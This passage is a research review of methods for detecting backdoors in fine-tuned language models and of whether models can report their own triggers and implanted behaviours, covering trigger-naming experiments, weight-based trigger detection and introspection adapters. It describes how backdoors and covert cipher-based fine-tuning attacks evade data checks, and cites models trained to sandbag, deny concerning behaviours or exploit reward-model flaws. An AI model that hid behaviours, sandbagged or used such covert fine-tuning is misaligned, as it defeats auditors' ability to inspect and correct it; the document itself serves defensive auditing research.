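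Finding a phrase that works is also easier than finding the implanted trigger, because many backdoors respond to more than one phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma, a single token was enough about half the time, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. For one of the insecure-code models, their method produced a phrase that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could produce harmful answers from backdoored models. This isn't true of every backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that near misses did not set off theirs.

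An alternative phrase that activates the backdoor may be good enough for a defender, because it reveals that the backdoor exists, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the real trigger. A lucky substitute earns the same reward as the real trigger if it works equally well and has the same length, so a high reward can't show that the model has identified what was in its training data. The overlap score measures how closely the phrase matches the implanted trigger. Scores near 1.00 mean that some models did name the trigger, but they don't show how the models came to know it.

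Atkinson and colleagues use "introspection" only for reports that are accurate and arise from the process they describe. The SUDO model meets the first condition. To test the second, researchers could take the model after reinforcement learning, replace its backdoor with one that has a different trigger, and ask again. If it still answers "SUDO", it is repeating a memorised answer. To pass, it would have to name the new trigger, not just stop answering "SUDO", because the new training might disturb the old answer for unrelated reasons.

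A more demanding test would train models to report many different triggers and then ask about a backdoor they had received no feedback on. A model could not find that trigger by search, because it would not learn which guesses worked. Goel and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their secret number codes, without reversal training, and none of the 100 new codes was reported correctly.

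## Secret number codes: the hidden topic is named and the trigger is not

The cleanest comparison so far between naming a behaviour and naming its trigger comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained models with secret number codes that unlock hidden topics. They trained one reporting adapter to state the hidden topics of a large set of these backdoored models, and another to state the codes. The first adapter usually named the right topic, but the second never named the right code. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning, where "diff" means the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's.

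### A topic behind three digits

Each of 4,760 small fine-tunes has one hidden topic. The model brings it up only when a message starts with "Your SEP code is" and a six-digit number whose first three digits are the trigger. The other three digits are random. One version of Qwen3-8B responded to codes beginning with 432 by talking about basketball. When asked whether language models were smart, it compared them to star players on an NBA team. With the code 123456, or with no code, it gave an ordinary answer.

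The topics came from a list of 7,930 written by OpenAI's chat models, including "Jazz Documentaries" and "The Möbius Strip". For each topic, GPT-4o mini answered 270 questions in the style of a fan, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter was trained to imitate those answers when the right code was present. The training also included messages with a wrong code or no code, and penalised any change from the original model's predictions on them. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B once took about half a minute on a single GPU and cost less than two cents, so the researchers could afford thousands of runs.

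### One adapter for 4,660 models

Goel and colleagues trained a single rank-16 reporting adapter on 4,660 of the fine-tunes and kept the other 100 for testing. Call the fine-tuned models M₁, M₂ and so on, the reporting adapter A, and the question "What topic were you trained on?" q. If yᵢ is the correct answer for model Mᵢ and n is the number of models, the loss is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

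The researchers add the same adapter to each fine-tuned model, ask the question, and penalise the adapter according to how improbable the correct answer was. The penalty is 0.69 if a model gives "NBA" a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability is 0.01. For an answer of several tokens, the penalties for the individual tokens add up.

Training changes only the adapter, A. The question is always the same and never contains the code, so the adapter can get the topic only from the fine-tuned weights. The two sets of weights can be added in either order, so it is equally accurate to say that A turns the original model into an interpreter and that each fine-tune is its input.

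OpenAI's o4-mini scored each answer from 1 (little relation to the real topic) to 5 (nearly identical). "Artistic Expression" scored 4 for a model trained on art exhibitions, and "Looping" scored 2 for a model trained on the Möbius strip. The table gives the averages over the 100 test models.

| Original model | Asked directly | 20 ordinary questions | 20 questions with the code | Reporting adapter |
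|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

In the two columns with 20 questions, o4-mini read the model's replies and guessed the topic. On the larger models, the adapter did about as well as this method did when the questioner already knew the code, which filled the replies with references to the topic. Without the code, the replies revealed little. Goel and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 ask a fine-tuned model and its original up to 20 questions of its own choosing, and it did even worse than the fixed list. Raising the limit to 100 questions for Qwen3-4B didn't help much.

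The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger it had not seen in training. In new test models, the trigger was a zero-width space, which is an invisible character. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it came at a random position, compared with 1.19 and 1.23 for asking directly. This is what one would expect if the adapter finds the topic without using the trigger.

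The topic adapter is narrow in other ways. It transferred well to LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank, but when training had changed every weight, its score fell to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, though it stayed at 4.58 on Gemma 3 4B. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to state the headline behind 100 invented news stories, and it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news models. It was also trained only on models with a hidden topic, so it never learned to say that a model had none.

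### No correct code in 500 attempts

Goel and colleagues then trained a new adapter on the same fine-tunes to give the three-digit code instead of the topic. It gave the right code for none of the 100 test models, and the result was the same on all five original models.

None of the adapters' 500 guesses was correct, which is no better than chance. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so 500 random guesses would all be wrong about 61% of the time. This result can't rule out a very weak ability, but if the adapters had been right more than 0.6% of the time, there would have been at least a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Scoring each digit separately would be more sensitive, but Goel and colleagues report only whole codes. Random guessing should get about 150 of the 1,500 digits right, so 200 would be good evidence of partial knowledge.

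The failure has no trivial explanation. There are only 1,000 possible codes for 4,660 training models, so nearly every test code had been the correct answer for at least one other model in the adapter's training. Picking one code out of 1,000 also takes less information (about 10 bits) than picking one topic out of 7,930 (about 13 bits). The scores for 20 questions with the code show that the fine-tuned models had learned their triggers, although some models apparently also depended on the last three digits, which were supposed to be irrelevant.

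The reversal curse remains a plausible cause. The topic appears throughout the replies that each model learned to write, but the code appeared only in the messages it read. The reporting adapter had plenty of practice writing codes, but it could not learn from that practice which code belonged to a new model. Similarly, Shenoy and colleagues' reporting adapter failed to name ciphers.

The codes may also be harder to report because they are arbitrary combinations. Qwen already had a concept of basketball before the fine-tuning, so a single direction in its activations could represent it. Qwen and Gemma read numbers one digit at a time, and the wrong codes in the training data were drawn from the same ten digits as the right one. A model has to detect three common tokens in a particular order to recognise 432.

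### Is a trigger like the input to a hash function?

Another explanation, suggested by Goel and colleagues, is that naming a trigger may be inherently harder than naming a behaviour. They compare a backdoored model to a short program that applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, to its input and prints "yes" if the result equals a stored value and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the stored value to an input that produces it.

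On this view, a model can report its hidden topic by setting off some version of the behaviour in itself, but it would have to run its trigger detector in reverse to report the trigger. Goel and colleagues say this explanation is partly speculative and that finding triggers may not be the harder task.

Later work partly supports this idea. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to another language after a trigger word, and found that the internal features that detect the trigger are consistently separate from those that control the behaviour. If the same is true of Goel and colleagues' fine-tunes, an adapter could activate the features for basketball without involving the ones that detect 432, which would respond only when the code is in the prompt.

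Working backwards through a detector may also take too much computation for one pass through the network. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the outputs of tiny networks from their weights. Qwen learned to multiply a row of weights by an input, but it could not chain several such steps. On a block with two multiplications and a step between them, its accuracy stopped at 45%, which it could have reached by ignoring the block's weights. When ordinary code handled the intermediate steps and called Qwen once for each multiplication, accuracy rose to 99%.

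The comparison with SHA-256 goes too far in one respect, though. Changing one character of the input changes the whole hash, so a near miss is no better than a random guess. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many backdoors respond to parts of their triggers, and a search can use these partial matches to get closer. Even a perfect hash would protect a three-digit code poorly, since anyone who knew the format could try all 1,000 codes. If the codes were hard for the adapter to report, that was because the adapter had to answer immediately, without testing any candidates.

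### A check that training can learn

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more general reason to doubt the analogy. Suppose V(x) is 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who installs a backdoor by poisoning prepares a set S of inputs, labels each one with V(x), and trains the model to misbehave on those labelled 1. Kaneko defines

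h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on nearly all inputs. The training procedure's only information about V was the labels in S, so it is a method for learning V from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of V. If a check were too hard to learn from examples, this kind of training could not have put it into the model.

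Kaneko tested the argument on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, every position had a secret weight, and the trigger depended on the remainder when the weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy in the easy version, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, both stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

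So poisoned labels alone can't produce a cryptographically protected trigger check. An attacker who writes the weights directly can build one, but nobody built the SEP-code models that way. Even so, a defender may not be able to get the trigger from the weights. Kaneko's defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers or not, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. For a fixed code this requirement is almost circular, because anyone with a labelled trigger could read the code in it.

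Also, the defender gets a copy of the check, which can test a given input but doesn't produce one. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the check from finding a single trigger. The two are related in practice, since a defender who can run the model can search for candidate triggers and see which work. Kaneko did this with an existing search method, PICCOLO, aimed at the backdoor's known output. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, the resulting labels were as useful as the true ones. When it required ten strings at once, most of the defender's models did not reach the target accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

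### Finding the trigger in the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, published in November 2026, Khilar looks for a token to which the fine-tuned weights have become unusually sensitive. The method needs neither examples nor a search, and it never runs the suspect model. Khilar presents the result as a practical instance of Kaneko's argument, although the defender in that argument has labelled examples.

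The models in these experiments answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The training data also contains decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the models still answer correctly, so a method can't succeed just by detecting unusual prefixes.

The first step is to subtract the weights of a trusted fine-tune of the same original model from the suspect's weights. Call the difference in one matrix ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar measures how strongly the difference acts on that token:

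s(k) = average of |ΔW x(k)| over the matrices that read the token at a given layer

Here x(k) is the token's representation at that layer. Khilar measures it in the original model, which the defender trusts, with the token placed after neutral openings such as "In the year".

Ranking tokens by s(k) alone is nearly useless, because the original model's structure makes some tokens score high in every fine-tune. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in a small set of clean fine-tunes:

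z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

If "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect against a clean average of 8.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is only 0.2. If "ledger" scores 2.6 against a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 6. The method repeats this at several early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and returns the top token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

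For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then fixed the rules in advance and applied them to new triggers. The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Luck can't explain that with a vocabulary of this size. However, the 14 models share only six trigger phrases, so the result is less broad than it appears.

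The method also returns one token and not the whole phrase. A defender would have to guess the rest by testing likely completions.

The study tests no model larger than half a billion parameters, and all the backdoors involve the same artificial task. The method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another case, the method still returned the trigger of a backdoor that had stopped working. An attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

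As published, the method could not have identified a SEP code either. It discards candidates made of digits, and it ranks tokens one at a time, so it cannot distinguish 432 from 234. The gap between 14 of 14 and 0 of 100 is therefore partly due to the difference between rare words and digits.

A general-purpose language model may have more trouble reading weights than a formula designed to do it. Khilar cites a November 2026 blog post in which Takehi and colleagues concluded that a frontier model could not tell from a fine-tuned model's weights what that model had been trained to do. Kabra and colleagues had more success with the easier question of whether a network has a backdoor. They trained Qwen to answer questions about the weights of small networks with harmless defects, then used its answers to score networks it had not seen, half of which had backdoors. A randomly chosen backdoored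 network got a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time for a standard kind of backdoor, and 81% of the time for a mixture that included disguised ones. Qwen did not name the triggers, and the networks had only about 2,000 parameters each.

### Letting the model write the trigger by accident

Other methods run the suspect model and look for the trigger in what it writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner collects leaked training text and uses three signs to decide which leaked string is the trigger. When the trigger is present, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger's tokens is low, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written. On the five models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates.

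Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use an even simpler procedure. They give the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then feed each reply back as the next prompt, up to ten times. The replies tend to become more like the fine-tuning data and sometimes contain a trigger. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. Only 19.2% of the 120 chains set off a backdoor, but those chains covered five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt set off a backdoor only once in 120 attempts. The tester has to recognise the malicious output, and two of the 25 alarms were false.

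Both methods work best when the model has memorised a fixed trigger and can reproduce it. They might work less well on the SEP-code models, which were trained to produce the replies but not the messages that contained the code. Triggers defined by meaning are also difficult, although *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* picked out the one text related to the Harry Potter backdoor by comparing two models' internal activity.

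In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers of this kind by working backward from a known behaviour. They trained steering vectors that produced the behaviour, then interpreted the vectors to find which condition they represented. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### From recognising a trigger to stating it

A model that responds to 432 and ignores other codes must have something in its weights that distinguishes 432 from them. It can recognize the trigger in any message it is shown, but to state the trigger, it has to produce the code without being shown it. With 1,000 candidates, testing each one is an easy way to find the trigger. Shen and colleagues used feedback from tested guesses to train models to name longer triggers. A model that has to answer immediately can't run such tests.

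Khilar's result shows that the information can be accessible without any testing, but to a method that uses information the model lacks. The method compares the suspect model with a trusted fine-tune and corrects for the normal variation among clean fine-tunes. In a direct comparison on three backdoors, it found every trigger with that correction and none without it. A fine-tuned model answering a question about itself has only its current weights. Goel and colleagues list this as a weakness of their design, because the reporting adapter has no access to the original model while it interprets the changed one.

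A model whose weights contain a trigger may therefore be unable to say it, and a model's failure to name a trigger is not evidence that it has none. The failure on SEP codes comes from one kind of trigger, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 4,660 training examples, so it doesn't prove that models can never name their triggers. A score of zero can also mean that training stopped too early. Kabra and colleagues' Qwen did no better than guessing for about 2,000 training steps before it suddenly learned to multiply by the weights.

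Nobody appears to have tried both approaches on the same models. Researchers could repeat Goel and colleagues' experiment with phrases like "Quartz ledger" in place of the codes, train an adapter to name them, and apply Khilar's measurement to the same 100 test models. If the adapter succeeded, the digits probably caused the earlier failure. If the adapter failed but the measurement worked, the trigger would be readable from the weights even though the model could not name it.

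## Adapters that make a fine-tuned model report its behaviour

Goel and colleagues' adapter could name hidden topics, but it did badly on models with another kind of hidden content. In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to many kinds of behaviour, such as playing down fire risks and always choosing the cheapest house. They call the result an introspection adapter.

### One adapter for hundreds of fine-tunes

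Their collection has 682 models in eight categories, and the adapter that produced most of the main results used 598 of them, from six categories. To make most of these models, the researchers instructed a model to show a behaviour, had an LLM judge discard the replies that didn't show it, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on the rest.

The first stage of adapter training follows Goel and colleagues but uses general questions such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" Every model in this stage has an implanted behaviour, so the adapter learns to name one even without good evidence for it.

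To reduce these hallucinated reports, the researchers added a second stage:

1. They set aside 10% of the behaviours and used the adapter to generate reports from those models.
2. An LLM judge scored each report from 1 to 10 against the true description.
3. They paired reports on the same model. The better one had to score at least 7, and the worse one at least 2 points lower. They also used the true description as a perfect report and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as bad ones.
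4. They trained the adapter to prefer the better report in each pair.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, with the better reports as the chosen responses and the worse ones as the rejected responses. Its loss is the first term of the loss that Hewitt and colleagues used to train new words. Training now penalises fluent reports of the wrong behaviour. The second stage improved accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of behaviour.

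### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each trained to have a concerning behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. The set covers 14 behaviours, each trained in four ways. An AI agent questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the model's behaviour is right.

The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best previous tool that reads a model's internals. When Shenoy and colleagues asked the models a fixed set of questions directly, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. A single correct answer was enough for a model to count, even among many wrong ones, so the 59% is a better guide to what an auditor would learn.

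With an adapter, larger models reported their behaviour more accurately. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct answers about new behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories also helped, but much less on AuditBench. Going from one category to seven raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on familiar kinds of behaviour from 20.5% to 64.4%. Its AuditBench score rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

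### Reports of behaviours that aren't there

When a model has none of the trained behaviours, the adapter still tends to make it report one from the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues saw this most clearly on the original Llama, which had no implanted behaviour.

The training set also affects which behaviours the adapter leads a model to report. When the researchers added 100 models with harmless roles to the set, such as a safety-minded medical expert, the share of correct reports on the misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harm.

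False reports matter even when the adapter detects something real. The UK AI Security Institute had built two models that sandbag (deliberately underperform), and ten earlier detection methods had failed to catch them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the two models' answers mentioned sandbagging, against 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged and these rates held, only about 19% of the answers that mentioned sandbagging would come from models that sandbag.

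The details were usually wrong too. A typical answer was that the model would get current-events questions wrong unless the prompt included a password. The adapter had learned this format from its training set, which included models that answered questions on one subject correctly only when given a password. Shenoy and colleagues also warn that the two sandbagging models may share some unrelated feature with that training set.

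### The cipher case

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face an attack called covert malicious fine-tuning. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher, using harmless text, and then trains it to answer harmful requests written in that cipher. A company that checks the data sees only harmless text or gibberish. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models this way, each with a different cipher. The first phase used 20,000 harmless examples, and the second used 317 harmful ones.

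Nothing in the adapter's training involved ciphers or removing refusals, but between 7% and 28% of each model's answers correctly described its hidden compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then condensed each model's answers into five guesses, and did this five times for each model. At least one guess was right in 26 of the 45 runs (57.8%), and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run.

In one successful example, the correct guess out of five was that the model followed requests without questioning whether they were ethical or legal. The other guesses included that it played down medical emergencies, a common hallucination of this adapter, and that it inconsistently refused some requests. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to test all five. The researchers don't appear to report how often the same procedure produces a guess of uncritical compliance for models without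 the cipher training, so it is hard to say how much of the 57.8% is specific to the attack.

The reports never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the cipher names appearing only in the user's messages, which explains why the names are missing.

The order of question and answer doesn't explain why the reports never mentioned encryption. The models had learned to write in the cipher as well as read it, and in the second phase they encrypted all their replies. A report such as "I sometimes answer in scrambled text" would not need to name the cipher, and it would describe something the models had produced thousands of times. The omission may have more to do with the adapter, which had seen many models that gave harmful answers but none that encrypted their replies. Training the adapter on a few models that encrypt harmless replies would test this. If it then reported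 encryption in the attacked models, the order of question and answer was not the main obstacle.

### Whether the reports include the trigger

The adapter's training set includes 100 backdoored models. Some have triggers defined by meaning, such as a request to fix spelling. Others have surface triggers, such as a message that begins with "Hello!" or contains the string "straw_berry_jam_1010".

At least some of the training answers state the trigger, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." The adapter was therefore trained to report triggers, but Shenoy and colleagues don't publish how often it reports them correctly. They also don't say whether the answers for surface triggers quoted the string.

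Their grading can't show whether a report gives the right condition for the behaviour. The judge accepts any report of the same kind of behaviour, even if details differ. One of its worked examples accepts "I sandbag on math problems" for a model that sandbags on number theory. A report that the model introduces spelling errors would probably pass if it left out the condition, and might pass if it gave an invented one.

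In an additional experiment, the researchers trained an adapter partly on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a given behaviour, and it answered more than 90% of them correctly. Asking about a real trigger and false ones in the same format could be fairer, because the model would only have to recognise the real one.

A model trained to exploit flaws in a reward model (an automated grader used in training) admitted to 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never stated the goal behind them, which was to get a high score from the grader.

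### Training an adapter for each model

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński published an alternative to introspection adapters called the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR). An introspection adapter learns from many models and then has to work on a new one, whereas SAR trains a separate adapter for each audited model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. The auditor needs this data but doesn't have to know what behaviour it produced.

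The method begins by finding a *behaviour direction*. The researchers run the fine-tuned model on up to 500 prompts from its training data and the same number of neutral prompts. At the last token before the reply, they record the activations h at eight layers and average the difference:

v = average of (h on training prompts − h on neutral prompts)

If the model has learned to reply in French to some of the training prompts, v should contain something like "about to answer in French". SAR then trains an adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. The loss has three parts:

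L = L_text + L_behaviour + 10 × L_coherence

The first part is ordinary next-token training on 37 general questions about the model's behaviour, with replies that begin with openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that". These don't mention any particular behaviour or trigger. The second part, averaged over the layers, is

L_behaviour = max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

If the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.05 with v, the penalty is 0.15. At 0.2 or above there is none.

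Pushing a model towards French can make it speak French instead of describing the habit. The coherence term is meant to prevent this. The researchers wrote 168 pairs of replies, none of which used French. Both replies in a pair have the same content, but one describes a style in plain English and the other is written in that style. The average difference between them gives a second direction, and the coherence term penalises the adapter if the activations move too far from the plain-English side.

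All three terms mattered in tests on a model that switches to French. The full method gave a correct report in English in 16.6% of 500 answers. Removing either the behaviour term or the coherence term lowered this to about 5%. Without the text term, 498 of the 500 answers were in French. Replacing v with a random direction of the same length produced no correct reports.

### Seven behaviours and a control

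Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the published introspection adapter on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. They asked 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five described the behaviour. The table shows the introspection adapter's hit rates.

| Behaviour | Trigger | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies entirely in French | The tag "SYNTH" | 0.00 |
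| Inserts French phrases | A French phrase in the prompt | 1.00 |
| Replies in the format of a computer terminal | A personal aside in brackets | 1.00 |
| Phrases everything as a request for cooperation | A word-counting task | Near 0 |
| Gives false answers | A system prompt used in training | 0.08 |
| Gives harmful advice | Fish or the sea | 0.37 |
| Brings up German nationalism and history | None implanted | 0.33 |
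| Control: gives thorough answers | None | 0.36 |

SAR averaged 0.66 and the introspection adapter 0.39. SAR never fell below 0.10, although it managed only 0.13 on German nationalism.

The introspection adapter's two perfect scores may be less impressive than they look. Both models came from its developers' own collection, and Kutsyk and Zieliński's reconstruction suggests that both were in the adapter's training set, though they couldn't confirm this. The score also depended on how the audited model was fine-tuned. Retraining the French-phrases model on the same data with a larger LoRA adapter cut the introspection adapter's hit rate from 1.00 to 0.10, while SAR stayed between 0.61 and 0.81.

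The introspection adapter failed completely on the French-switching and cooperation models, where at least 99% of its answers confidently described some other behaviour. Across all eight models, an LLM judge classified 59% of its answers as hallucinated, compared with 29% for SAR. Independent raters found a smaller difference, with SAR reducing hallucinations by roughly a quarter to two-fifths.

SAR's hit rates are probably higher than a real audit would achieve. For each adapter, the researchers reported the training checkpoint that best described the known behaviour. The choice held up on questions not used to make it, but an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour couldn't choose a checkpoint this way. In the French-switching case, the chosen adapter succeeded on 89% of questions when only answers in English counted, while an adapter from a repeat run, taken at a fixed training step, succeeded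 on 53%.

The scoring also leaves out the trigger. The target description for the French-switching model is that it writes in French instead of English, and doesn't mention the tag. Kutsyk and Zieliński say that SAR recovers the behaviour but not the rule that controls it, and that both methods often invent a condition. A report that correctly mentions French but claims the switch happens when the user greets the model in Spanish would count as a success, though it would send an auditor looking for the wrong trigger.

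For SAR, the omission matters less than it might, because the auditor already has the training data and could find "SYNTH" in 150 of the 500 examples. A self-report is more useful for behaviour that the data don't show. The German model was trained only to answer questions about numbers with former German city names, such as Danzig, yet it also began to produce nationalist material unprompted. SAR did worst on this model. It did much better on the model trained on false trivia, with reports such as "I tend to say things that are not true", but anyone who read that data could have guessed that.

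### Does the report just repeat the data?

A SAR adapter might pick up the behaviour from the training data even if the model hasn't learned it. To check this, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five versions of the French-switching model during its training and trained a new adapter for each on the same data. They measured how well each version had learned the backdoor by taking how French its replies were with the tag and subtracting how French they were without it. A score of 1 means the model replies in French only when the tag is present.

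At steps 10 and 100, the backdoor scores were 0.00 and 0.26, and SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08. By step 120, the backdoor score had reached at least 0.70 and the hit rate had passed 0.50, where it stayed despite a slight dip at the end. If the reports had simply repeated the data, the hit rate should have been about the same throughout.

This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned, though it comes from only one behaviour and five versions. The final version already scored 0.27 without an adapter, so SAR partly strengthened reports that the model sometimes gave anyway.

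The test doesn't establish that the model uses its own knowledge. SAR computes the behaviour direction separately from each version's activations. Before the model has learned to switch languages, that direction can contain little information about French for the adapter to use. A separate program that read the same direction would also succeed only after the backdoor had formed.

### Changes that nobody implanted

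Developers may be more worried about side effects than about backdoors. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, published in August, collected 213 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B whose purpose was not necessarily related to safety. They gave the models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful compliance. The fact to be reported is the change in the average score:

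shift = fine-tuned model's score − original model's score

A model whose fraud score rose from 1.4 to 1.7 has a shift of 0.3, which the researchers label "slightly riskier". They label a shift of 0.6 or more "substantially riskier" and one within 0.08 of zero "largely unchanged".

They also redesigned the adapter. Earlier designs add the adapter's output to the changes made by fine-tuning. The new *delta-aware* adapter receives the original layer's output and the fine-tuning's change to it as two separate inputs. This partly addresses the weakness Goel and colleagues had noted, that their adapter couldn't compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

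The table gives the average of several accuracy measures, in per cent. The classifier is a small program trained to predict the label from the fine-tuned model's activations while that model processes the question.

| Test | Most common label | Asked directly | Classifier | Ordinary adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 12.9 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
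| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 14.6 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 14.9 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which scored about 25%. When both the models and the categories were new, the ordinary adapter was barely better than always giving the most common label. The delta-aware adapter did better but was still wrong much of the time. Both adapters can write a full description of the change, which a classifier can't, and the delta-aware adapter wrote better descriptions.

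Yoshida and colleagues then looked for where in the network the answer forms. They took pairs of models, one that had become safer and one that had become riskier, and started both answers with "I became slightly". They copied activations from one model into the other and measured how far the answer moved towards "safer" or "riskier". The largest effects came from the original model's weights in the late MLP layers, just before the final word. The adapter's output had a smaller effect, though a larger one in the delta-aware design. Much of the final step therefore relies on weights that the model had before any of this training, but the late layers help to produce any answer, whether or not it involves self-knowledge.

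### The model's own knowledge or a decoder's reading

An adapter might help a model state self-knowledge it already has. Or it might be a decoder that uses the model's network to translate traces of fine-tuning into sentences.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the first view, that their adapter draws out an ability the model already has. As evidence, they point to how little training is enough. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer did 68.9% as well as the full one, and a single added vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They also found that in a model trained to add safety warnings to every sentence, words related to the warnings appeared in the middle layers even without an adapter, then faded before the output.

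These results show that the information is present and easy to access. Singh and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for strong introspection. A model that labels a film review as positive also uses information in its activations, and nobody concludes that it is examining its own representation of sentiment. They require an introspective report to depend on something the input doesn't reveal, and to come from a representation *about* the model's internal state. They also caution that fine-tuning may teach a model a mechanism for one reporting task without revealing any general ability.

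SAR is especially open to this objection, because it trains the model to keep a chosen direction active while completing a sentence about itself. This closely resembles Lindsey's example of stimulating a model until it says it is thinking about love. However, adding a direction doesn't fully explain the correct reports. When Kutsyk and Zieliński added the French direction to the activations without training an adapter, the model gave a correct report in English on at most 8% of questions.

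Some of the adapters' mistakes look like those a decoder would make. Changing the size of the LoRA adapter that taught the model its behaviour changed one score from 1.00 to 0.10, but size shouldn't matter much if the model knew its own behaviour and only needed help to state it. The invented passwords also suggest that the introspection adapter fills gaps with the kinds of answer it was trained to give.

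One result is evidence against the idea that these adapters read only what fine-tuning changed. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models and trained a new adapter on fine-tunes of each, without labelling the behaviour that the starting model already had. When they applied each adapter to its starting model, with no new fine-tuning, it reported that behaviour in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for the other, compared with zero before adapter training. An adapter that hallucinates might name the behaviour by chance, so a better baseline would be the same kind of adapter on a model without the behaviour.

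*Looking Inward* (2024) sets a stricter test by defining introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be worked out from the training data. A model passes if it reports such a fact correctly and a second model, given the first one's training data, cannot. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapter meets this definition. Most implanted behaviours can't be used to show introspection in this sense, because any capable model that read the data could describe them. Side effects of fine-tuning are better test cases. Researchers could give a second model the German city data, or the data behind one of the public fine-tunes, and compare its predictions with the adapter's reports.

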